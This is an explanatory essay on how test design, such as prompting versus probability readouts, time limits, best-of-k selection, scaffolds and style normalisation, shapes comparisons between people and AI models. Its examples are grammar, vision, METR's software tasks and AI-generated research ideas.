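A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. A tester with access to these probabilities can read them directly instead of asking the model a question. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate both methods with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". The tester can enter just this phrase and check whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is", or quote the phrase in a question and ask which word is most likely to come next.

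As with the grammar questions in the first section, answering adds a task, because the model has to treat the phrase as a quotation and give its prediction in a different place. Hu and Levy tested six models, the newest being versions of GPT-3.5. The direct measurement nearly always gave the best score.

Llama 2 got 66% of the puzzle sentences right when it had to write answers. When Rakshit and colleagues instead compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", the expected answer was more probable on every puzzle. Comparing that 100% with people's 85.2% would be unfair to people, because it would compare the model's competence with people's performance, in the first section's terms. People's score includes slips and lapses of attention, and nobody can read the probabilities in a person's head.

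Dentella and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the new puzzle study, but three of them had already made a similar objection in an earlier dispute about grammar. In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) call it the problem of double standards. People had judged sentences one at a time, while Hu and other researchers had compared the probabilities that models gave to a correct and an incorrect version of each sentence. The models did almost perfectly on these pairs.

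To hold the models to the same standard as humans, Leivada and colleagues looked for a single cut-off that would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. For 13 models, the best cut-off sorted only 55% to 61% of sentences correctly. In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), they repeated the charge that uneven standards had inflated the models' results.

The cut-off test is very harsh, because a sentence's probability depends on much more than grammar. Suppose each normal word has a probability of 1 in 10, and a grammatical mistake lowers one word's probability to 1 in 1,000. A correct sentence of ten words then has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, while an incorrect one of five words has a probability of 1 in 10 million. The incorrect sentence is a thousand times more probable just because it is shorter.

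Length is only part of the explanation. When Leivada and colleagues averaged over the words in each sentence for two older OpenAI models, the cut-off did slightly worse. Rare words and unusual events also make a sentence improbable. A pair such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" keeps all these factors nearly constant.

Leivada and colleagues rightly reply that people can tell a sentence is wrong without seeing a second one, which limits what the pairs can show. A model that prefers the correct sentence in each pair has learned something about the rule, but it may still give a bad answer to a user who asks about a single sentence.

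The two sides also disagreed about answers that didn't follow the instructions. One model was supposed to reply with C for correct or N for incorrect but instead wrote a sentence about a teacher giving a lesson on the Civil War. Hu's team left the reply out, while Leivada and colleagues would count it as wrong. Leaving it out makes sense in a test of grammar, but it should count in a test of how useful the model is as a grammar checker.

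### Extra demands on small models

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether extra work of this kind hurts weaker models more. Young children often fail a task because they misunderstand the question or forget parts of it, while older children understand and remember it.

One of the tests uses a grid of digits with the last group missing. The first row is 5 9 3, 8 9 2 and 1 9 7. The second is 8 4 7, 1 4 3 and 5 4 2, and the third begins with 1 2 2 and 5 2 7. The middle digit stays the same within a row, so the missing group has a 2 in the middle. The first digits in each row are 1, 5 and 8 in some order, so the missing group starts with 8. The last digits are 2, 3 and 7 in some order, so it ends with 3, and the answer is 8 2 3.

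A tester can have a model write its answer, or can compare the probabilities the model gives to a fixed list of options. Suppose the correct answer is 8 2 3, and a small model gives it a probability of 10%, more than any other option on the list, but gives 12% to a group of digits that isn't on the list. The model would be marked right in the comparison, but its written answer would probably be wrong.

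Hu and Frank tested 13 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The difference between the two methods tended to be smaller in larger models, although in one family of models it barely changed with size. They also tested one model at ten points in its training, and comparing options showed progress on the grids earlier than written answers did.

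Guessing could explain part of this gap. A model that understands nothing will sometimes pick the right option but almost never write the right digits, so the weakest models would show a gap even if they had no hidden ability. Another experiment avoided this problem by measuring the probability models gave to the last word of a passage, either directly or after a question asking for the next word, with no list of options to guess from. The gap again shrank as models got larger.

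A tester who saw only the written answers might conclude that small models lack the ability altogether, the mistake Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight. The models date from 2024 or earlier and were not trained to follow instructions, so the size of the effect will differ for today's chatbots. But the result is still a reason to be careful when a test seems to show that only large models have an ability.

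### Instructions and practice with nested sentences

Instructions and practice can also change whether people or models score higher. Researchers often test grammar with nested sentences such as "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed". Here the boy saw the dog, the dog chased the cat, and the cat meowed. The reader has to remember three nouns and match them to the verbs in reverse order.

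Earlier studies had found that people scored above chance on deeply nested sentences where language models failed. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, Lampinen (2024) noticed that only the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, they did better than the people. Ying and colleagues cite this work to show why people and models need to be tested under carefully matched conditions.

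A prompt is only roughly equivalent to a practice session, because a model has access to its prompt throughout the test while a person has to remember what they practised. But giving one side no preparation matches the conditions even less well. The original ranking did not show that models were unable to handle the grammar.

In a later study, *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) gave 24 volunteers one sentence each so that nobody could get used to the format. The table compares their scores with those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on sentences that describe plausible events. The model's scores are averages over easy, medium and hard questions.

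| Levels of nesting | People | Claude without extended thinking | Claude with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 80% | 89% |
| 2 | 67% | 70% | 84% |
| 3 | 39% | 61% | 86% |
| 4 | 72% | 58% | 86% |

People outscored Claude 3.7 Sonnet at two of the four levels when it answered without extended thinking, and at none when it could reason first. The human scores are very rough because each comes from three people answering six questions about a single sentence. This probably explains why people seem to do better with four levels than with three. Newer models have replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even its higher scores are likely to understate what models can do now.

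### Pictures chosen by people's mistakes

In vision research, the choice of network and pictures can create a difference between people and machines. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) first returned to the same-or-different problems that Firestone had cited as a difference that survived. Kim and colleagues' networks, which had at most six layers, had failed on such problems. Funke and colleagues used a 50-layer network already trained to recognise photographs. It reached high accuracy with 28,000 training images, whereas Kim and colleagues had used a million.

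With only 1,000 images, the larger network still did worse on these problems than on problems about the positions of shapes. People can learn them from a handful of examples, but they start with years of visual experience, so the comparison can't show whether people would learn faster than the network from the same starting point.

Funke and colleagues also repeated Ullman and colleagues' experiment with small patches of photographs. Ullman's team had cropped or blurred each picture step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object, then measured the *recognition gap*, the drop in accuracy between the smallest patch people could recognise and the next step down. If 90% of people recognise one patch and 20% recognise the next, the gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

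On these patches, the average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machines. Ullman and colleagues took this as evidence that human vision uses features and processes that the machines lacked. But the choice of patches favoured people, because the patches came from the point where human accuracy fell sharply, so people were bound to show a large gap.

Funke and colleagues therefore used the network's own responses to select its patches. They started with the whole picture, cropped or blurred it in several ways and kept the version the network recognised best. They repeated this until the network gave the correct object a probability below 50%. On the original photographs, the average gap was now 0.99. For a picture of glasses, the network's probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in a single step.

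The human figure is the share of people who recognised a patch, while the machine's figure is the confidence of one network. Different people fail at different points, which makes the average human drop less steep, so the network's steeper drop does not mean that it was more sensitive than people. The experiment does show that a sharp drop is not unique to people, though people and the network depend on different details.

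Srivastava and colleagues had already found the opposite bias. When a machine chose the patches, a network showed a fairly large gap and people showed a small one. The original study's reasoning would then imply that people lack something critical for recognising objects, which is plainly false.

These networks are now far out of date. As the HumanVQA results showed, some newer models answer questions about pictures better than people who can look for as long as they like.

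## Engineering tasks with different time limits

A programming task can take a full working day, so anyone who compares engineers with AI *agents* (models whose scaffolds let them run programs and act on the results) has to decide how long each side may work and how many times it may try. People and agents use extra time differently, so these limits can determine which side does better.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, published RE-Bench in 2024. It consists of seven machine-learning research tasks, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe them:

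- Two tasks reward speed. One is to make a script that trains a language model run faster without changing what it does, and the other is to write a fast program for a graphics chip.
- Three depend on how well a language model predicts text. The engineer has to repair a damaged model, build one without using division or exponentiation, or use small training runs to predict the best settings for a run at least 50 times larger.
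- Two count successes. The engineer turns the small, old model GPT-2 into a chatbot, or builds a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming problems.

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. On RE-Bench, where a program computes every score, they had eight hours to get the best score they could. They could use AI tools, so their scores may overstate what people can do without them.

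Kwa and colleagues count an agent's attempt as a success if it reaches the average score of the experts who worked for seven to nine hours. If the experts' scores are spread evenly around that average, about half of them would fail, so an agent that passes half the time is roughly level with a typical expert. The pass mark also depends on how long the experts had. With only two hours, they would presumably have scored lower, so the same agent would have passed more often.

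### One attempt or several

An agent with eight hours does not have to spend them all on one solution. It can make four separate two-hour attempts and submit the best, which researchers call *best-of-k selection*, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an agent has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Reporting the best of five attempts therefore almost triples the agent's score, even though its ability hasn't changed.

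Reporting the best of an agent's several attempts is fair if the agent can tell which attempt is best. For the training script, it can time each version and keep the fastest, as long as it checks that the script still does the same thing. An engineer would do the same with several drafts. But in the task about predicting settings for a large training run, the agent could find out which prediction is right only by doing the large run, which the rules forbid. If the tester scores five predictions and reports the best, the agent benefits from information that the person never had.

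The programming task has a similar problem. Its final score comes from 175 problems that the scaffold's builder does not see. An agent may choose between scaffolds by trying them on practice problems, but choosing the one that does best on the 175 gives it an unfair advantage, like a student who sits an exam five times and keeps the best mark while everyone else sits it once.

The formula can also promise too much when p is an average over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its average was therefore close to 50%, and the formula would predict 97% after five attempts. If the mixed tasks each had a 50% chance, the true figure would be only about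 66%, because repeating an attempt does not help on tasks that the model never solves. (Some of the "never" tasks may only be rare successes. A task with a 5% chance would show no success in six attempts about three-quarters of the time.)

An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each task in half of the set per two-hour attempt, and no chance of solving the rest. A checker picks out any successful attempt. People make one long attempt at each task, starting slowly but continuing to improve.

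| Time allowed | Model's attempts | Model solves | People solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 8 hours | 4 | 44% | 45% |
| 32 hours | 16 | 50% | 80% |

The model does better than the human experts with a two-hour limit, about as well with eight hours and much worse with 32. All three results are correct, but a headline that included only one would mislead readers about the others.

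Four engineers working eight hours each would also use 32 hours in total. If each had an independent 45% chance of success, at least one would succeed 91% of the time. As with the pooled diagnoses on SDBench, the real figure would be lower. But comparing the best of 16 model runs with a single person gives only the model the benefit of selection.

### Tasks measured in human hours

METR now summarises many of its results as a *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. Kwa and colleagues combined RE-Bench with 97 longer software tasks and 66 that take seconds, and fitted this curve to each model's results:

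chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 50%, so a model succeeds half the time when t equals h. In the data, the task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeeded 50% of the time. At a ratio of five, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

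For most tasks, t is the average time of the people who succeeded. On the longer software tasks, METR kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. The people who would have needed the most time are probably also the most likely to give up, so leaving them out makes a task look shorter than it is. Models then get credit for shorter tasks than they solved.

METR left the failures out because its pay scheme rewarded people for successes and for speed, so someone stuck on a task could earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on. When Kwa and colleagues counted the failures and calculated a time horizon for people in the same way as for models, it came to about 90 minutes, although people were paid for up to eight hours on a task. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so this method would have put it ahead of the experts in 2025. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure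 artificially low.

Models also give up on tasks, and METR counts this against them. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed attempts by o1 and attributed 16 to abandoning the task too early, which included submitting an answer without checking it. There is a case for treating people and models differently here, since the model had no better-paid task to move on to, but the rule still favours people.

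In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous writer estimated how much such choices matter. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, so a two-hour horizon would become 2 hours 34 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between individual people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate of progress is much more certain than the length of the horizons.

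Another way to compare models with people is to find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to that of people. This comparison is even more sensitive to the human baseline. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as those in METR's baseline on the longest tasks, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 35.9 minutes, according to a sensitivity analysis quoted in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong discussion. The projected date for models to reach human level moves much less, from early to late 2026.

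Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This adds minutes without making the underlying problem harder, as does writing out one's reasoning. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found a pattern that this may help explain: tasks hardly became more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

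### Newcomers and maintainers

Most of METR's timed experts had never seen the code they were working on. To find out how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from one of METR's own software projects to both the project's regular maintainers and outside contractors. Maintainers graded the solutions as they would a colleague's work, with a score of 1 meaning they could accept the solution as it was.

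| Problem | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's grade | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 14 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 18.6 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and two of them still produced worse work. (The ratio for Issue 8 is probably too low, because the contractor's solution needed changes before anyone could use it.)

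The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times but were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. Issue 11 required adding simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed to complete it in about 30 attempts. That is surprising for a five-minute task but about what one would expect of models from 2024 on a 93-minute task.

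At these ratios, tasks that take a newcomer an hour would take a maintainer about 3 to 12 minutes. METR says that its two-hour tasks are best thought of as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. A company can therefore use a model's time horizon directly when deciding whether to use an agent instead of a contractor, but not when deciding whether to replace its senior engineers.

The ratios come from four problems in one project, so they don't give a general conversion rate. METR designed most of its tasks to need little background knowledge, so a maintainer's advantage would often be smaller on them. The advantage probably also shrinks on long tasks, since the hour a newcomer might spend learning how a project works is half of a two-hour task but a small part of a 30-hour one.

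Contractors new to the project often did not know its tools and methods. The models knew them but had trouble keeping track of the larger codebase. The time a contractor takes on a task can therefore predict a model's success fairly well on average but poorly for any one task.

### Time horizons in late 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's most recent tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics,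 where a program can check the solution.

Models do worse on tasks where no program can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Best-of-k selection would help least on tasks like these, because somebody would have to recognise the best attempt.

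As models' time horizons get longer, the human side of the comparison depends more on estimates. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the human times for the rest. Timing people on long tasks takes a lot of work. Timing three people on each of thirty 30-hour tasks would take 2,700 hours, more than the 2,529 hours of human work behind the whole 2025 paper.

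In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, cites a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task set it was then using. Longer tasks, like those METR added in November, can raise that ceiling, but the resulting horizons still depend on how accurately human completion times are known.

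Companies' own records suggest much shorter horizons on everyday work than METR-style tests do. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

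Naam estimated the models' METR results from their scores on other benchmarks instead of using METR's own measurements, so the ratios are rough. If the companies measured their tasks by the time their own staff need, part of the gap could come from the difference between the time newcomers and maintainers take. That difference was at most about 18-fold, so it would not explain the whole gap. Much of the rest may arise because real research tasks are less clearly specified than METR's and harder to check.

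### How much the scaffold matters

An agent can also score below its ability because its tester set it up badly, with weak prompts, missing tools, too small a budget or a faulty scaffold. Such a model is called *under-elicited*. METR tries to avoid this by testing scaffolds on a small, separate set of practice tasks, which also reduces the risk of overfitting to the real test.

Many programmers suspect that METR's general-purpose scaffolds hold models back, but METR (2026) found no clear evidence of this in February. It compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the programming scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR randomly resampled the results many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a basic scaffold, which lets the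 model act, look at the result and act again, in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% of the samples, which is not enough to show that Codex is worse.

METR limits the number of tokens a model can use in each attempt. Raising Claude Opus 4.5's limit from 8 million to 32 million with Claude Code also barely changed its preliminary time horizon. This result comes from one model with one scaffold, and METR thinks that small improvements, such as a prompt encouraging the agent not to give up early, might have helped moderately.

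The transcripts show how a scaffold can lower a model's score. Codex and Claude Code are mostly used with a person watching, and GPT-5 often ended its work under Codex by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. On a task with a limited number of queries, Claude Opus 4.5 several times used up most of them with an automatic script that did not print the results. The scoring program also rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR corrected those scores by hand. Without the correction, models would have lost points for spacing, which the test was not meant to measure.

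Scaffolds made more difference to some older models. When METR moved its tests to a different software platform, which also changed the scaffolds, GPT-4o's horizon on the original tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78. Both models had significantly lower success rates on the new platform. But on the enlarged set of tasks, the two platforms gave nearly the same horizons (116 and 119 minutes for o3). For recent models on METR's tasks, switching between competent scaffolds therefore seems to matter less than changing the people or the time limit.

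### Equal hours, equal money or equal attempts

An equal limit of eight hours favors agents because they usually work several times faster than people. They often write a program in one go and need to look up less, so they can try many more things in that time. For a company with an urgent deadline, that is a real advantage, and equal hours are the right comparison.

It can also be unclear whose hours to count. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a training script, and METR counted only the time people spent actively working. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. If METR had stopped the Fable 5 group at 4.4 hours and let the Opus 4.6 group continue to eight, the two models would have appeared equally useful.

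Comparing AI models and human experts on equal budgets accounts for the price of extra computation. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At $100 an hour, that would pay for 230 hours of an engineer's work, or almost 29 eight-hour days. A result that took such a budget should be compared with one engineer's afternoon of work only if the claim is just about what is possible at any price. Equal-budget comparisons go out of date quickly, because the price of computation falls much faster than engineers' pay.

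Giving models and people the same number of attempts would stop either from benefiting from extra tries, but their attempts are not equivalent. A model can start again with no memory of its last attempt, while a person remembers what went wrong. A person's single long attempt may also include several false starts that would count as separate attempts for a model.

Any budget a tester chooses should include the time spent finding the successful attempt. In METR's experiment with its own software project, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade each solution, so reviewing five attempts would take 17.5 minutes. A maintainer could fix Issue 11 in five minutes, so choosing the best of five attempts would have taken longer than fixing the issue by hand, even if one of the attempts had been perfect.

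## Research ideas rewritten in one style before review

Judging a research idea takes experts, who have to read a description of it, and good writing can make an ordinary idea look better than it is. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared a model's ideas with those of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle language. They had all the ideas rewritten in one style to try to keep differences in writing from affecting the result. Reviewers who did not know where each idea came from rated the model's ideas as more novel. In a follow-up study, other researchers carried out some of the ideas, and the model's lead disappeared.

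### How the study matched people and the model

Si and colleagues used online research groups, Twitter and a conference to recruit people with at least one paper at a major AI venue. Forty-nine researchers, 36 of them PhD students, each wrote one proposal within ten days, spending 5.5 hours on it on average. Each received $300, and the writers of the five highest-scoring ideas received another $1,000.

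All the ideas were about prompting, specifically better ways to word and organise requests to a language model. Such projects are cheap enough for someone else to carry out later. Each researcher chose one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias or improving computer code, and the model produced an idea on the same topic. This prevented either side from scoring higher by choosing more fashionable topics.

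People and the model had the same instructions, sample proposal and template. The template had sections for a title, the problem, the motivation, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal to look like the sample. This step, called *style normalisation*, prevents graders from recognising or rewarding an author's manner of writing. The prompt allowed changes only to wording and formatting, apart from updating the names of some older models. Si checked that every human proposal had kept its content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human and AI ideas apart were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

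The AI ideas came from a scaffold around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The scaffold searched for related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. It expanded these into full proposals and ranked them in a tournament of paired comparisons.

Reviewers scored three groups of 49 proposals. The researchers wrote the first group, and the second contained the proposals the model ranked highest among its own. For the last group, Si chose the best of the model's proposals by hand, and about a third of these were also in the second group. The 79 reviewers wrote 298 blind reviews for $25 per review. Some had also written proposals, but nobody reviewed their own or one from their own institution.

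### Scores for novelty and feasibility

The table shows the average scores from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the model | AI ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

On the novelty scale, a 5 meant that an idea differed from existing work but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant that it probably differed enough. Human ideas averaged just under 5 and AI ideas closer to 6.

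Reviews of the same idea are not independent, and some reviewers are more generous than others, so Si and colleagues tested the difference in novelty scores in four ways. It was statistically significant in each. The model-ranked AI ideas scored 0.80 points higher than the human ideas when every review counted separately (p < 0.01) and 0.76 points higher when each idea counted once (p = 0.03). Reviewers who had scored both kinds gave the AI ideas 0.94 points more on average (p < 0.01). The difference was also 0.76 points in a statistical model that accounted for ideas, reviewers and topics together (p = 0.02).

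The evidence for a difference in feasibility is much weaker. The abstract describes the AI ideas as "slightly weaker on feasibility", and they scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower in every analysis, but the difference was never statistically significant. Si and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to settle the question.

Feasibility scores also barely correlated with overall scores (0.10), while excitement scores correlated strongly (0.85). Reviewers apparently gave little weight to whether anyone could carry out the idea. They also disagreed with each other a lot. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into halves and compared which ideas each half put in the top and bottom quarters. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and 72% for full papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference.

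### Handicaps from the template and the rewriting

A shared template can still handicap one side. A researcher's best argument for an idea may be a promising early result or years of experience with a particular kind of data, and the template had no section for either. This didn't hurt the model, which had neither. The template did call for detailed test cases and a fallback plan, which take a person time to write and a model almost none. AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and human ones 902, and the rewriting prompt did not allow adding or removing details to even out the lengths.

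Si and colleagues used the template to get both the researchers and the model to include the details needed to carry out an idea. Without it, the researchers might have left out even more. The model's proposals were longer, but that did not always help them, since reviewers often complained that they were vague about how the method would work.

Having a model rewrite the ideas could also have favoured the AI-generated ones. Following its prompt, the model removed numbered citations but kept those that named an author. Reviewers found the human ideas better grounded in existing research, so researchers who cited by number may have lost some evidence of this.

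The prompt also forbade renaming any method, so some of the model's style remained. One human proposal was titled "Translation with LLMs through Prompting with Long-Form Context". An AI proposal on the same topic was titled "Linguistic Pivot Constellation", which sounds more original before anyone has read the method. Si's check could show that the content had survived, but not whether a name or a change of emphasis affected the scores. To measure that, different reviewers would have to score the original and rewritten versions of the same ideas.

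Heavier rewriting hides more of the author's writing style but gives the rewriting model more influence over the content. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) summarized and paraphrased human and AI ideas in five stages, and one of its authors checked 1% of the results. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) used a model to extract the main idea from each of thousands of published papers and rewrite it as a motivation and a method. If the model misses what made a paper original, the human idea scores lower because of the model's mistake.

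### Ordinary ideas against selected ones

The researchers were probably not submitting their best work. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 49 said they had come up with their idea on the spot. On average, they ranked it in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on, only slightly above the median. The model generated about 1,400 distinct ideas across the seven topics, and reviewers saw only the 49 it ranked highest, or 3.5%.

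A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Si and colleagues' statistical model estimates that ideas differed in novelty with a standard deviation of about 0.64 points, after allowing for differences between reviewers. Suppose one researcher's ideas vary by the same amount and follow a bell curve. Moving from the 43% mark to the top 10% is then a gain of 1.1 standard deviations:

1.1 × 0.64 ≈ 0.7 points

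That would have nearly closed the 0.76 gap. The true gain could be much smaller, because the researchers rated their ideas on overall quality, and a researcher's best idea may not be the most novel.

As with best-of-k selection in programming, it matters who chooses. The model chose the second group itself, so Si's judgment did not contribute to that group's lead on novelty. The third group's results reflect a model working with an expert, and nobody picked the best of several human proposals in the same way. The paper discloses that Si had also expected the AI to win, while Yang and Hashimoto had expected no difference.

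Si and colleagues accept that the researchers may not have given their best ideas. To address this, they planned a comparison with papers accepted at EMNLP 2024, a major NLP conference. They generated AI ideas on 23 of its topics in July 2024, before the papers came out, and registered the analysis in advance.

Reviewers may also fail to notice that an idea isn't new. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and asked them to look specifically for similar existing work. The experts judged that 24% were paraphrases of earlier work or had borrowed significantly from it. Si's reviewers could also search for earlier papers, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to some, but they averaged only 32 minutes per review and had to score four other qualities. An equally thorough search of human proposals might also find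 copying. Si and colleagues had removed one of the 50 human ideas because it was essentially a paraphrase of a published abstract.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to turn 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas into finished projects. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether it came from a person or the model. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and worked an average of 103 hours for $20 an hour and a $600 bonus. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

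The researchers could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the method. They made about three changes per project for both human and AI ideas, and reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea and code quality. Researchers working on human ideas spent longer, 113 hours against 94, which may have helped those projects somewhat.

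The table compares scores for the same 43 ideas before and after the work. "Effectiveness" means expected effectiveness before and actual results after.

| Measure | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | AI's lead, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | +0.87 → −0.17 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | +1.25 → −0.59 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | +1.17 → −0.66 |
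| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | +0.79 → −0.56 |

The AI ideas led on all four measures before execution and trailed on all four afterward. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, which is strong evidence that the AI ideas had looked better on paper than they turned out to be. It is less certain that the human ideas were better after execution, because none of their leads is statistically significant when each idea counts once. The leads become significant on every measure except novelty when each review counts separately, but that method treats four or five reviews of the same project as independent evidence.

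Part of the fall may be due to chance. The 24 AI ideas had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, while each full group of 49 AI ideas averaged about 5.5. Ideas that score above their group's average often had generous reviewers, and new reviewers tend to score them lower. Measured from the full groups' averages, effectiveness falls by about 1.4 points for AI ideas and 0.3 for human ones. The AI ideas then fall by 1.1 points more than the human ones, instead of 1.8, which is still a large difference.

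The reviews help explain the change. Reviewers of proposals often assumed the method would work, and one wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the experiments had shown such improvements. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

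Some AI proposals had impressed reviewers with plans that were too expensive. One promised to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, which a reviewer called a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used a language model as the rater instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Six AI ideas, but no human ideas, lost a human evaluation in this way. Leaving those six out barely changed the results, so such plans explain only a little of the fall.

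Proposal scores were also little help in predicting which of these projects would succeed. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. The true correlations could be higher, because there were few projects and reviewers disagreed a lot.

Matched formats and blind review could not have prevented this. In the notation of the first section, they reduce m − h but do not change M − H, the gap in whatever the reviewers are scoring. In the 2024 study, reviewers scored the appeal of a proposal, which turned out to be a poor predictor of the quality of the research that followed. Better style normalisation would only have made the measurement of appeal more accurate.

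Both studies cover only prompting research and one model from 2024, and newer models may write ideas that hold up better.

### Newer comparisons

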